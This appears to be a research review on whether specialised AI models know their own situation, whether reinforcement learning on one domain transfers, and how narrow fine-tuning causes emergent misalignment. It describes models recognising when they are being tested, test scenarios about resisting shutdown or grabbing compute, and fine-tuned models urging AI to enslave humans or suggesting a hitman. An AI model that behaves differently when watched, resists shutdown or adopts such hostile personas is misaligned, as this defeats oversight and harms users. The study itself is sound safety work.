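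The OLMo 2 base model, whose training text included chatbot conversations, mentioned AI systems in the third person in 29% of its passages. It rarely wrote as an AI system, and 74% of the cases where it did came from prompts to continue a story about a chatbot.

Fine-tuning on example conversations raised the model's share of first-person passages. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote about six first-person passages for every hundred that mentioned an AI in the third person. In the finished chatbot, first-person passages were almost twice as common as third-person ones. The phrase "as an AI language model" never appears in Pythia's training text but appears at least 2,400 times per billion tokens in the example conversations used for OLMo 2.

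Even then, the finished model applied the label inconsistently. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts. Without the markers that separate the turns of a chat, it mostly went back to behaving like the base model. These models had at most 1.4 billion weights, and larger ones with more training may apply the label more consistently.

What a specialised model knows about its own situation may therefore depend a lot on the model it was built from. A legal assistant built from a chatbot starts with a model already trained to call itself an AI. A base model has learned about AI from text but hasn't been trained to identify itself as one, and fine-tuning it to sort invoices won't change that.

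### Telling a test from real use

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. After each transcript, they asked a model up to five questions, such as whether the exchange was meant to get a task done or to measure performance. The transcript's score is

*P* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *vₖ*) / *k*,

where *k* is the number of questions and each *v* is 1 if the answer points to a test and 0 if it doesn't. Four "test" answers out of five give a score of 0.8.

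They then calculated AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real exchange, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

This measures what a model can do when asked. It may never consider the question unprompted, so Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition. Style also affected the scores. Every model rated conversations with one version of Claude as more like real use than conversations with other models, and differences in which model wrote the transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores for real exchanges.

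Smaller models do worse. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and 24 did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Making a model ten times larger added only about 0.07 to its score, while training it to follow instructions added 0.05 to 0.17. So this ability, like the habit of speaking as an AI, seems to depend heavily on the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

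Many models also recognised the format of tests, such as multiple-choice questions, rather than their purpose. Nayan and colleagues used prompts that separated format from purpose, including real requests rewritten to look like exam questions. The best score fell to 0.622, and one version of Gemma 2 dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, about the same as guessing.

Some specialised models may receive no cues that distinguish a test from real use. A model that reads X-rays, for example, could receive exactly the same kind of image in a test as in a hospital. A coding assistant can receive such cues, because a made-up project can differ from a real one in many small ways.

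### Signals inside the network

Asking a model whether it is being tested may itself suggest that it is. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, avoided this by reading the internal activity of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. They built a probe by taking the difference between the model's average activity in two conditions, such as "testing" and "deployment" answers, which gives a direction *d*. A new prompt's score is the average of *h* · *d* over its tokens, where *h* is the activity at each token. A high score means the prompt looks like a test.

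Their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.829 on questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset. The one they used for most of their work reached 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction and 0.584 for a rule based on the prompt's length. On four sets of deception tests, this second probe classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts as tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found similar signals in all six models it studied.

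Format can mislead such probes too. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on the usual data, standard exam questions and ordinary chats. It labelled 94.5% of real requests rewritten in exam format as tests, but none of the conversational test prompts. A second probe, trained on all four combinations of format and purpose, mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten requests. However, she tested it on new examples from the same four collections it was trained on, so it may have partly learned to tell the collections apart.

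It is also unclear how much models use these signals. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama to do badly on a test, then added their probe's direction to its activity. This restored less than 5% of its lost accuracy. Nayan and colleagues had more success adding a similar direction at three layers of a smaller Llama model. The model became less likely to comply with harmful requests when pushed towards "real use" and more likely when pushed towards "test". Random directions had no such effect, so the signal does influence that model's behaviour.

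Different measures of test recognition also rarely correlate with each other. Nayan and colleagues compared six across their models and found a significant correlation in only one of the 15 pairs. A model that identifies tests well when asked doesn't necessarily have a strong internal signal, and vice versa.

### Predicting its own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models' statements about themselves are true of them in particular. They measured how models behaved in nine sets of situations, then asked the models to predict the results. In one set, a user disagreed with a model's correct answers in various school and university subjects, and the model had to predict how often it would give in on each subject. Blandfort and Pawar then calculated the correlation between predictions and behaviour, where 1 is perfect and 0 means the predictions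 are no help.

| What the model received | Whose behaviour it predicted | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | Its own | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation | AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | Its own | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | AI agents in general | 0.28 |

The last column always compares a model's predictions with that model's own behaviour. So a model's opinion of AI in general was at least as good a guide to its own behaviour as its opinion of itself. Other models' predictions about *themselves* were a better guide still, with an average correlation of 0.35. Larger and newer models weren't detectably better at predicting their own behaviour. Talking about themselves clearly made the models underestimate their harmful behaviour.

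Similar behaviour across the models doesn't explain this result. In tests of whether they followed company policies while using tools, most of the reliable variation was specific to each model, but the models' predictions missed it.

A probe that responds strongly to an exam question shows that the model represents the question as test-like, but not that it represents *itself* as the thing under test. A model trained on text about how people test AI could recognise the signs of a test in any transcript, including another model's. Showing that a model recognises that it is being tested itself requires separate evidence, because even first-person statements turn out to draw mostly on a general picture of AI assistants.

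But general knowledge of AI systems may be enough for planning. A model can infer from what is true of AI systems in general that it can't finish a task after someone turns it off. Blandfort and Pawar's results therefore weaken the evidence for self-knowledge more than the case for strategic awareness. General knowledge might be less useful to a specialised model, though, since one that controls a chemical plant may behave quite unlike a typical chatbot.

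### Shutdown and computing power

Carlsmith's two test questions are about whether a model knows what shutdown and extra computing power would mean. Tests on these subjects often measure what a model would choose rather than what it knows.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used Claude to write 4,174 scenarios in which a model picks one of two actions. In one scenario, an AI's operators ask it to find ways to keep running after an emergency shutdown signal. In another, an AI can request more computing resources than its task needs. In each scenario, one action is "misaligned", meaning that it would help the AI gain or keep power against its developers' intentions. Even if a model always picks the other action, that doesn't show how well it understands shutdown.

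In one of their checks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 picked the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, but 99% of the time when asked to pick what an AI that valued self-preservation and power would choose. GPT-5.2 can therefore recognise which of two actions serves those aims. However, recognising such an action in a list is much easier than thinking of it while planning, and GPT-5.2 is a general model rather than a specialised one.

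### The missing tests on specialists

Testing specialised models would give the most direct evidence, but very little of this testing seems to have been done. The studies of whether models recognise tests used general models. No published study appears to have measured the whole set of abilities before and after narrow fine-tuning, or in a language model trained on only one field.

The closest evidence comes from Blandfort and Pawar, who fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour they had trained on, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their answers partly described how they had behaved before. The improvement didn't spread widely to other kinds of behaviour. The study shows that narrow training can add a little self-knowledge, but it doesn't show whether training on chemistry or law would remove any.

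Researchers could use a fairly simple experiment to test whether a specialised model knows its own situation. They could take a base model and a chatbot made from it, fine-tune both on the same legal documents, and ask both the same questions about shutdown, testing and their own nature before and after. Adding a third model trained only on legal text would show how much of this knowledge comes from general pretraining. The questions would need several formats, because a model trained to fill in forms might fail an ordinary quiz on things it still knows.

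For now, the best guess comes from indirect evidence. Moderate fine-tuning leaves much of a model's factual knowledge in place, so a specialised model made from a chatbot probably retains the knowledge of what an AI is and often calls itself one. A specialised model made from a base model may contain the same facts without applying them to itself. A network trained only on protein data very probably has none of this knowledge.

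### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers could try to prevent a model from learning about its situation by removing the relevant text before pretraining. The best-developed work on this concerns dangerous biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter with two main stages:

1. A program looks for blocked terms, such as "pathogen". Documents without any of them stay in the training data.
2. A small language model reads the rest and judges what each document is actually about. Examples labelled by experts taught it to tell dangerous material from ordinary biology.

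The second stage might pass a leaflet about washing hands that mentions pathogens, but it should reject a paper on making a virus more infectious. It matters that the first stage uses little compute, because pretraining data can contain hundreds of millions of documents. According to Tice and colleagues, this work showed that careful filtering can leave a model with very little knowledge of a chosen technical subject.

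Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens. This reduced medical ability as much as removing whole documents did, with less harm to other abilities. The filter worked better in larger models, and the largest needed about 7,000 times as much computation to reach a given level of medical skill as it would have without the filter.

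Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights, one of them on data filtered to remove most discussion of AI and stories about evil machines such as HAL 9000. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents. The filtered model chose the misaligned action in 31% of one set of scenarios, compared with 45% for a model trained on unfiltered data. On another set, the figures were 22% and 40%. After further training as assistants, the two models averaged 48% and 49% on seven general tests, so the filter reduced general ability only slightly.

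This is encouraging for anyone who wants to filter text about AI, but it doesn't show that the models failed to understand their situation. Tice and colleagues deliberately kept basic knowledge of AI in the data, told the models in each prompt that they were AI systems, and measured their choices rather than their knowledge.

Later training can also restore the knowledge. In Šekrst's study, models learned to speak as an AI from the example conversations, so a developer would have to filter those as well. Researchers who train models on old books face the same problem with modern facts. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, limited the answers in their model's instruction training to words from the historical documents to keep later knowledge out.

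### Inferring what the filter removed

Even a perfect filter removes only explicit statements, so a model may still work out the missing facts from scattered hints. Karvonen's chess network, for example, learned to estimate players' skill from their moves alone. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which models could describe habits they had learned, such as making risky decisions or writing insecure code, though they had not been trained to describe them.

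Tice and colleagues also found that training documents affect a model's behaviour in situations the documents don't cover. When they added millions of invented documents about well-behaved AI systems to one model's training data, its rate of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% in scenarios the documents covered and from 40% to 6% in scenarios they did not.

None of these experiments removed all text about AI and then tested whether a model could work out that it was an AI. In each case, the training data contained many consistent traces of what the model learned. Strong chess players leave evidence of their skill in every game, whereas a filtered collection of chemistry papers may contain almost no evidence about how a company tests its AI systems. Drexler's point that some facts can't be inferred applies best to details like these.

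Broader facts are much harder to hide from a model. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a language model trained only on text from before 1931. That text predates chatbots but describes factories, strikes, monopolies and wars. If someone told the model it was a machine, it might well infer that its owners could switch it off like any engine. Models like this would be good for testing this kind of inference, because researchers know the training text contains no direct account of modern AI.

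In the same example, a filter that removed every mention of AI would leave much strategic awareness untouched, because it would keep most of what people have written about gaining power over other people. A business specialist needs some of that knowledge to do its job, so its developers couldn't remove all of it. They would also have to control what the system reads at work, because a single email about replacing it next month could reveal what the filter had removed.

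## Whether reinforcement learning on one domain builds general reasoning and agentic skill

Developers also make specialists through reinforcement learning, which rewards a general model's own attempts at one kind of problem. Fine-tuning on examples usually leaves a model's other abilities about the same or somewhat worse, but reinforcement learning might improve them. A model rewarded only for correct maths might also get better at planning, so a developer trying to build a narrow system could end up with a more capable planner.

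Researchers test this by measuring a general model on a range of tasks, rewarding it for success in one domain, and measuring it again on everything else. Most of them use a training method called GRPO or a close relative of it. The model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt gets a score of

*A* = (*R* − mean of *R*) / (standard deviation of *R*),

where *R* is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at the same problem. Training makes attempts with a positive *A* more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, none of them stands out and the model learns nothing from the problem. So the method mostly works by strengthening things the model already does some of the time.

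### Training on mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a general model with 14 billion weights, on the same maths problems. One copy was trained to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model, and another was rewarded for each correct final answer. The average score on four maths tests rose from 27.7% to 49.8% for the imitation-trained copy and to 53.8% for the rewarded copy.

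The two copies differed much more outside maths. On four tests of skills such as conversation and following instructions, the imitating copy fell from 45.7% to 21.1%, while the rewarded copy rose to 53.2%. On four other reasoning tests, in science, medicine, coding and planning, the average rose from 30.2% to 45.3% with imitation and to about 51% with reward. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 published models and found that maths gains transferred to other tasks more reliably in those trained by reward.

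The largest gain came on ACPBench, a set of questions about plans and actions, where the rewarded copy went from 10.7% to 65.4%. Most of that gain probably reflects how Huan and colleagues tested the untrained model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained the same base model on the same problems and got a similar final score, 66.1%, but their untrained model scored 54.3%. That leaves a gain of about 12 points as evidence that maths training builds planning skill.

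Cheng and colleagues also trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 maths problems. The table gives scores before and after reward training.

| Test | Qwen (Huan and colleagues) | Qwen (Cheng and colleagues) | Gemma (Cheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about planning | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
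| Calling software tools | not tested | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Spotting false answers | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

Qwen's and Gemma's scores moved in opposite directions on 8 of the 14 tests outside maths. Both models got worse at following instructions, spotting false answers and refusing harmful requests, so reinforcement learning causes forgetting too. It still did less damage than imitation, which lowered Gemma's score on all 14 tests and Qwen's on 10.

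Something other than model family may explain the difference between the two models. Google had already trained Gemma to follow instructions, whereas the Qwen model came straight from pretraining. Gemma also gained far less in maths itself. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for school students, its score rose from 25.9% to 28.4%, while Qwen's rose from 14.3% to 33.1%.

Transfer also depends on the training domain. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates statistical guarantees on accuracy, rather than plain scores, for models that each specialise in one of four domains. When these models were tested outside their training domain, the guarantees improved on the base model in 9 of 12 cases. Maths training helped in all three other domains, while training on database queries made maths worse. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports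 a similar asymmetry in a model with 4 billion weights, where training on other domains disturbed maths and science more than it disturbed logic and puzzles.

### Choosing among strategies

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by dividing an answer into two steps. The model picks a strategy, such as working backwards or trying every case, and then carries it out. The probability of a particular answer by a particular strategy is therefore

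*P*(strategy) × *P*(answer, given that strategy).

Rewarding correct maths answers makes the strategies behind them more likely, and the new preference spreads to other problems that the model represents in a similar way. In the simplest version of their theory, long training leaves the model using only the strategies that the training problems favour most, in the same proportions as before. For a new task, the probability of picking a strategy that works becomes

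*P*(favoured and works) / *P*(favoured),

where both probabilities come from the model before training.

Suppose a model derives its answer step by step 20% of the time, tries every possibility 30% of the time, and responds at once the other 50%. Maths training then eliminates the immediate responses and leaves the other two strategies in the same proportion, so their shares rise to 40% and 60%. On a physics problem that only a derivation can solve, the model's chance of picking the right strategy rises from 20% to 40%. On a request that calls for one short response, that chance falls from 50% to zero. Both changes happen even though the model has learned nothing about physics and may still be able to give a short response.

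Something similar happened in a test where Qwen had to give five facts about axolotls. The base model made one correctly formatted call to a software tool and stopped. The maths-trained model made the same call, but then invented the rest of the exchange and repeated the call, so it failed.

To look for such shifts more widely, Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers from each version of Qwen to each of 240 questions, and used another language model to group the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. One coding question was to find the smallest difference between two numbers at least a given distance apart in a list. The base model used binary search, an efficient method, in 8 of its 16 answers, and the maths-trained model used it in all 16. This switch is consistent with the maths-trained model's better coding scores, but Cheng and colleagues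 don't show that it caused them.

The same process can remove an efficient method. When 5,000 coding problems were added to the training, Qwen's success rate on a set of competition problems rose from 19.7% to 31.6%. But on one of those problems, which the base model had solved in 375 of 1,024 attempts, the trained model failed every time because its programs were too slow. One of the base model's correct programs sorted the numbers first. Training may have made the model less likely to use this strategy, even though it included coding problems.

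Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, found that a strategy learned on one task may not even carry over to harder versions of that task. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another and asked for two inputs that would produce a given output. After reinforcement learning, the model solved about 90% of such problems with functions it hadn't seen, and it worked backwards through the code 85% of the time. On three harder sets, it worked backwards less than half the time. It often guessed whole strings one after another until it reached the length limit, and its accuracy on the hardest set was 6%.

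Adding problems with only one correct input almost doubled the model's use of working backwards on the harder sets and raised its accuracy there. The added problems were no more similar to the harder sets than the original ones were, but they made each backward step more certain, which made working backwards more useful. So two specialist models can look equally good at their own task and still behave very differently on an unfamiliar one.

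### From puzzles and games to other problems

Puzzles are a stricter test of transfer from maths than science questions, which look fairly similar to maths problems. Puzzles share little with maths except general operations such as guessing, checking and backtracking.

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four kinds of logic puzzle. This training included no maths. They then gave the model 32 attempts at each of 100 very hard maths problems and counted the problems it solved at least once.

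| Training | Maths problems solved within 32 attempts |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 16% |
| Imitating another model's puzzle solutions | 23% |
| Imitation, then reward for solving puzzles | 29% |
| Imitation, then reward plus a bonus for unusual correct solutions | 36% |

Imitation alone accounts for 7 of the 20 points. Maniparambil and colleagues needed imitation because the starting model almost never solved a puzzle, so reward alone would have given it little to learn from. Plain reward raised the number of problems solved by only six out of 100. On a set of 123 competition problems, the full method beat imitation alone by 3.3 points.

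They also labelled the parts of the model's written reasoning. After plain reward training, unbroken runs of calculating, checking and setting up the problem were about twice as long on the maths problems. But the model tried out tentative ideas 70% less often and backtracked 80% less often. The bonus for unusual solutions brought both habits back. Plain reward made the model better at following a line of reasoning through but less likely to abandon a bad one, which matters for planning because a planner has to consider alternatives.

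Games differ even more from written problems, because each move changes what the player faces next. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) turned more than 300 games and game-like tasks into grids of text characters, in which a language model moves by naming an action. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 of these tasks, another on 100 maths problems and a third on 100 coding problems, using largely the same method. They gave each copy three attempts at 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated reasoning tasks.

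The untrained model got 56.0% right, the coding copy 59.0%, the maths copy 62.3% and the games copy 63.5%. The games copy beat the maths copy only when each answer could run to 32,000 tokens. With limits of 2,000 or 8,000, the maths copy did better. Each copy came from a single training run, so another run might reverse such a small lead.

The gain over the untrained model is much larger, but some of it may come from finishing more answers within the length limit. At the longest limit, the untrained model ran out of room in 22.6% of its answers, compared with 6.5% for the copy trained on games. The games copy showed no clear change on maths competitions or on tests of fixing real software. Some of the Reasoning Gym tasks are games, but the model also improved on the others.

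A hundred tasks drawn from mazes, dungeons and arcade games aren't very narrow training either. *Gym-V* (2026) found that training on a broad range of visual tasks helped with unfamiliar kinds, while narrower training could hurt. Improvements carried over less often between multi-turn games, and training on one game sometimes made the model worse at another.

### Agents in unfamiliar environments

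Tests in which a model acts step by step are closer to the planning that Carlsmith describes. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights in one of five text environments at a time, then tested them in all five. The environments were an online shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world.

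On average, scores in the unseen environments rose by 3.32 points for the smaller model and 3.44 for the larger one. In the environments they trained in, the same models gained about 51 and 41 points. Of the 40 combinations of model, training environment and unseen environment, 28 showed a gain and 12 a loss. These are the results for the larger model, in points:

| Trained in | Change there | Average change in the other four | Best other result | Worst other result |
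|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | +57.9 | +4.8 | Grid world, +12.2 | Household, −2.4 |
| Search engine | +14.9 | +5.9 | Shop, +18.5 | Household, −9.8 |
| Crafting game | +47.3 | +6.7 | Grid world, +11.0 | Search, +1.0 |
| Household | +65.4 | +3.1 | Grid world, +5.9 | Search, −1.6 |
| Grid world | +21.8 | −3.2 | Crafting, +5.6 | Shop, −18.3 |

Training on search raised web-shopping scores by 7.67 points in the smaller model and 18.48 in the larger one. In the case Xi and colleagues describe, the untrained model typed the customer's whole request into the shop's search bar. The search-trained model had learned to look for the key details and then pick them out of the results, which both environments reward.

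In the grid world, the model learned a harmful habit. The environment lists the available actions at every step, and the model came to depend on the list. Its score in the shop fell from 28.59 to 10.25. Both results fit Cheng and colleagues' explanation for maths, although habits like these are much more specific than a general ability to plan.

Xi and colleagues found little forgetting when they trained a model in one environment after another. A model trained in the shop scored 86.5 there before training on the crafting game and 86.32 afterward. A company could therefore add several agentic skills to one model without losing the earlier ones, and that model would no longer be very specialized.

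Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, got a less encouraging result with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used the shop, the household, a simulated science laboratory and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Scores in the environments they didn't use for the final training fell in 16 of 18 comparisons. The original model almost never succeeded in the shop or the laboratory, so they gave it some training beforehand to have a score to measure. Some of the falls were therefore losses of newly learned skills rather than of abilities from pretraining.

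They found that two features of an environment were associated with better scores elsewhere. These were the amount of information the model has to read at each step, measured in characters, and the difficulty of the planning, measured by the number of steps an attempt takes. The laboratory and Sokoban, which were high on both measures, preserved performance elsewhere best, and the household preserved it worst. Sokoban looks nothing like a laboratory, so surface realism doesn't seem to explain the ranking. In most of these comparisons, the better environments only did less harm to performance elsewhere, although people sometimes describe them as transferring more.

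There is better evidence that training with rich information improves performance in other environments than that training on hard planning does. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of richer information by adding irrelevant text to half of the training attempts, for example by placing a monitor showing a shopping page in the simulated household. Total scores in the other environments were 5.7% to 42.5% higher than after the same training without the extra text. They didn't vary the difficulty of planning in this way. Attempts also averaged 42.0 steps in the household and 44.0 in Sokoban, and that difference is small to base a general rule on.

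### New skill or easier access to old skill

Reward training might give a model general skills that it lacked, or it might make the model use skills from pretraining more often. Researchers try to tell these apart by giving the untrained model many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

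If reinforcement learning only makes a model use an existing skill more often, the model should do better than before when given one attempt at a problem, but little better when given a thousand.

That is roughly what happened in maths. On the 2024 AIME, maths training raised Qwen's single-attempt success rate from 15.7% to 33.5%, but with 1,024 attempts, the base model solved 27 of the 30 problems and the trained model only 25. Those two lost problems are weak evidence, because the base model solved one of them only three times and the other only once.

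BoxNet, a task from Reasoning Gym, gave the opposite result. Maths training raised Qwen's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Cheng and colleagues point out that this needn't mean the model learned a new skill. If the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has only about a 10% chance of solving it in 1,024. If training raises its success rate to 1%, it will almost certainly solve it in that many. We therefore can't tell from these results whether the base model lacked the skill or showed it very rarely.

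The same difficulty affects another apparent sign of new skill. In 12.7% of its answers, the maths-trained Qwen used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. But if the base model uses a strategy 1% of the time, there is about an 85% chance that it won't appear in any of 16 answers.

Several other findings support the view that reinforcement learning makes existing abilities easier to access. Creus Castanyer and colleagues improved performance on a wide range of problems with 100 rounds of training on 100 tasks, which seems very little for learning to reason from scratch. Maniparambil and colleagues deliberately chose a starting model that already knew a lot of maths, and they attribute its gains to getting better at searching and checking what it knew. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of training environments, also concludes that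 reinforcement learning in some domains mainly draws out knowledge a model already has.

Reinforcement learning may do something between giving a model access to skills it already has and teaching it new ones, since a model can learn to combine old skills in new ways. The puzzle-trained model already knew how to calculate and how to check a result, but training with a plain reward led it to alternate between the two for much longer. Similarly, a person who learns to keep checking a long calculation can solve problems they couldn't solve before, without learning any new operation. For problems that need many steps, describing this as mere access to existing skills would understate the change.

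Easier access therefore explains most of the measured transfer, though new combinations also contribute. The studies trained models with 3 to 14 billion weights, mostly for a few hundred rounds or fewer. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer training did increase the range of problems a model could solve, so easier access may explain less of the transfer as developers train larger models for longer.

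### What reward training does to a specialist

If reinforcement learning mainly builds new general skill, the base model is a poor guide to what the trained model can do. A company might reward a model only for scheduling deliveries and find that it also plans much better in unrelated settings. Testing the base model wouldn't reveal that, so the company would have to test the trained model on tasks very different from scheduling.

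If the training mainly makes the base model's existing abilities easier to access, those abilities set a rough limit on what a specialist made from it might do. Developers could estimate that limit by sampling the base model many times or trying different prompts. They would also have to interpret low scores outside the specialty cautiously, because in Cheng and colleagues' theory, training can make a model unlikely to choose the right strategy without removing its ability to carry it out.

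On both readings, rewarding a general model for completing long tasks gives it practice at pursuing an objective, on top of the broad knowledge it has from pretraining. But none of these studies tested strategic awareness, such as whether a model's plans take account of money, computing power or its own off switch.

A network trained from scratch on one game has no pretrained skills for reinforcement learning to draw out. The Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues examined had to learn planning from the game itself, so in that sense planning was a new skill. Such a network takes in a grid of squares and outputs a direction to move, so nobody could give it a maths problem or a shopping request.

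Liu and colleagues could test a Sokoban-trained language model on household and laboratory tasks only because the model could already read and write about those settings. A network trained only to play a game lacks that ability, so its narrowness gives little reason to expect that a language model trained by reinforcement learning on the same game will also be narrow.

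## How narrow fine-tuning can change behaviour on unrelated tasks

Narrow training can change how a general model treats people, as well as its skills outside the training domain. In the best-known example, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). Each answer consisted only of code with a security flaw, and nothing in the conversation mentioned the flaw.

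On new programming tasks, the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The researchers also asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second AI model judged about 20% of the answers to be misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people. In some of these, the fine-tuned model wrote that AI should enslave humans, or advised a user who was tired of their husband to consider hiring a hitman. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The researchers call this effect of fine-tuning emergent misalignment. In a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%.

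### The same code with a different request

Betley and colleagues compared this model with three others:

- One learned from similar examples in which the code was secure.
- One learned to comply with harmful requests, which is known as jailbreaking.
- One learned from the same insecure code, but the user had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class about security.

None of the comparison models showed similar misalignment. The result for requested insecure code is the most informative because the code was identical, so flawed code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters, since giving a user unsafe code seems malicious when done secretly but not when the user asked for it. A referee quoted in the journal's *Peer Review File* offered an explanation that doesn't depend on intent, which is that the educational requests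 gave the model a strong harmless context to respond to.

The same referee argued that the training might only have removed the model's habit of refusing. The jailbroken model is evidence against this, because it complied with harmful requests without becoming broadly hostile. The insecure-code model gave harmful answers to innocent requests, even though it usually still refused harmful ones.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect without using code, by training GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Correct advice on the same subjects didn't cause it. They also produced it by reinforcement learning, rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. Rewards contain no examples of malicious behaviour to copy, so they suspect that training draws on something already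 present in the model.

### Characters learned in pretraining

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate "features". They found the features that became more active after the harmful fine-tuning, then added or subtracted each one to see how the model's answers changed.

The most influential feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", responded to pretraining text in which morally dubious characters speak. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues obtained similar results in four models with public weights in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). When they searched a million web documents for text connected with such features, they found recurring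 stories about villains and domination.

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning strengthens whichever ones make the training answers more likely. An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a model gives 1% weight to a malicious character, who writes insecure code 90% of the time, and 99% to a helpful one, who does so by mistake 5% of the time. The malicious character is 18 times as likely to write insecure code, so if the model updated its weights by the rules of probability, that character's weight would rise to 15% after one example of insecure code, 77% after two and 98% after three. But if the user asks for insecure code, both characters supply it equally often, and the malicious one stays at 1%. Real fine-tuning doesn't perform this calculation, but the example fits both the main result and the educational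 control.

### Why the broad change may be easier to learn

A model could in principle learn to write insecure code without changing its other behaviour. However, work by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, cited in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), shows that models learn general misalignment much more easily, judged by efficiency and stability, than misalignment confined to one task. According to the summary in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the broad solution is more stable, fits the training examples better and has more influence on the kind of text found in pretraining.

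One likely reason narrow fine-tuning can change behaviour on unrelated tasks is that keeping the change narrow requires the model to learn an extra restriction. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice would also have to learn to give bad advice only in medicine. If all the training examples are about medicine, none of them penalises the model for giving bad financial advice as well.

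Zhang and colleagues trained versions of a model on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate rose and fell to try to reach a narrower solution. No version was clearly better aligned than another that had learned the financial examples equally well.

Other researchers have come closer to keeping the effects of fine-tuning narrow, but with extra work. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, used a misaligned model's answers to identify a small set of weights that contributed to such answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks. They removed those weights before fine-tuning. The model still learned the narrow behaviour but showed less misalignment elsewhere. In most cases, removing weights identified with one kind of training data also reduced the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on another.

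A LessWrong post, *flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment*, describes adding strange instructions to the start of the training conversations. The resulting models misbehaved more narrowly than in ordinary emergent misalignment. They misbehaved on the training topic, but the strange instructions also triggered misbehaviour on any topic. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) cites a comparison in which no method kept the misbehaviour perfectly narrow.

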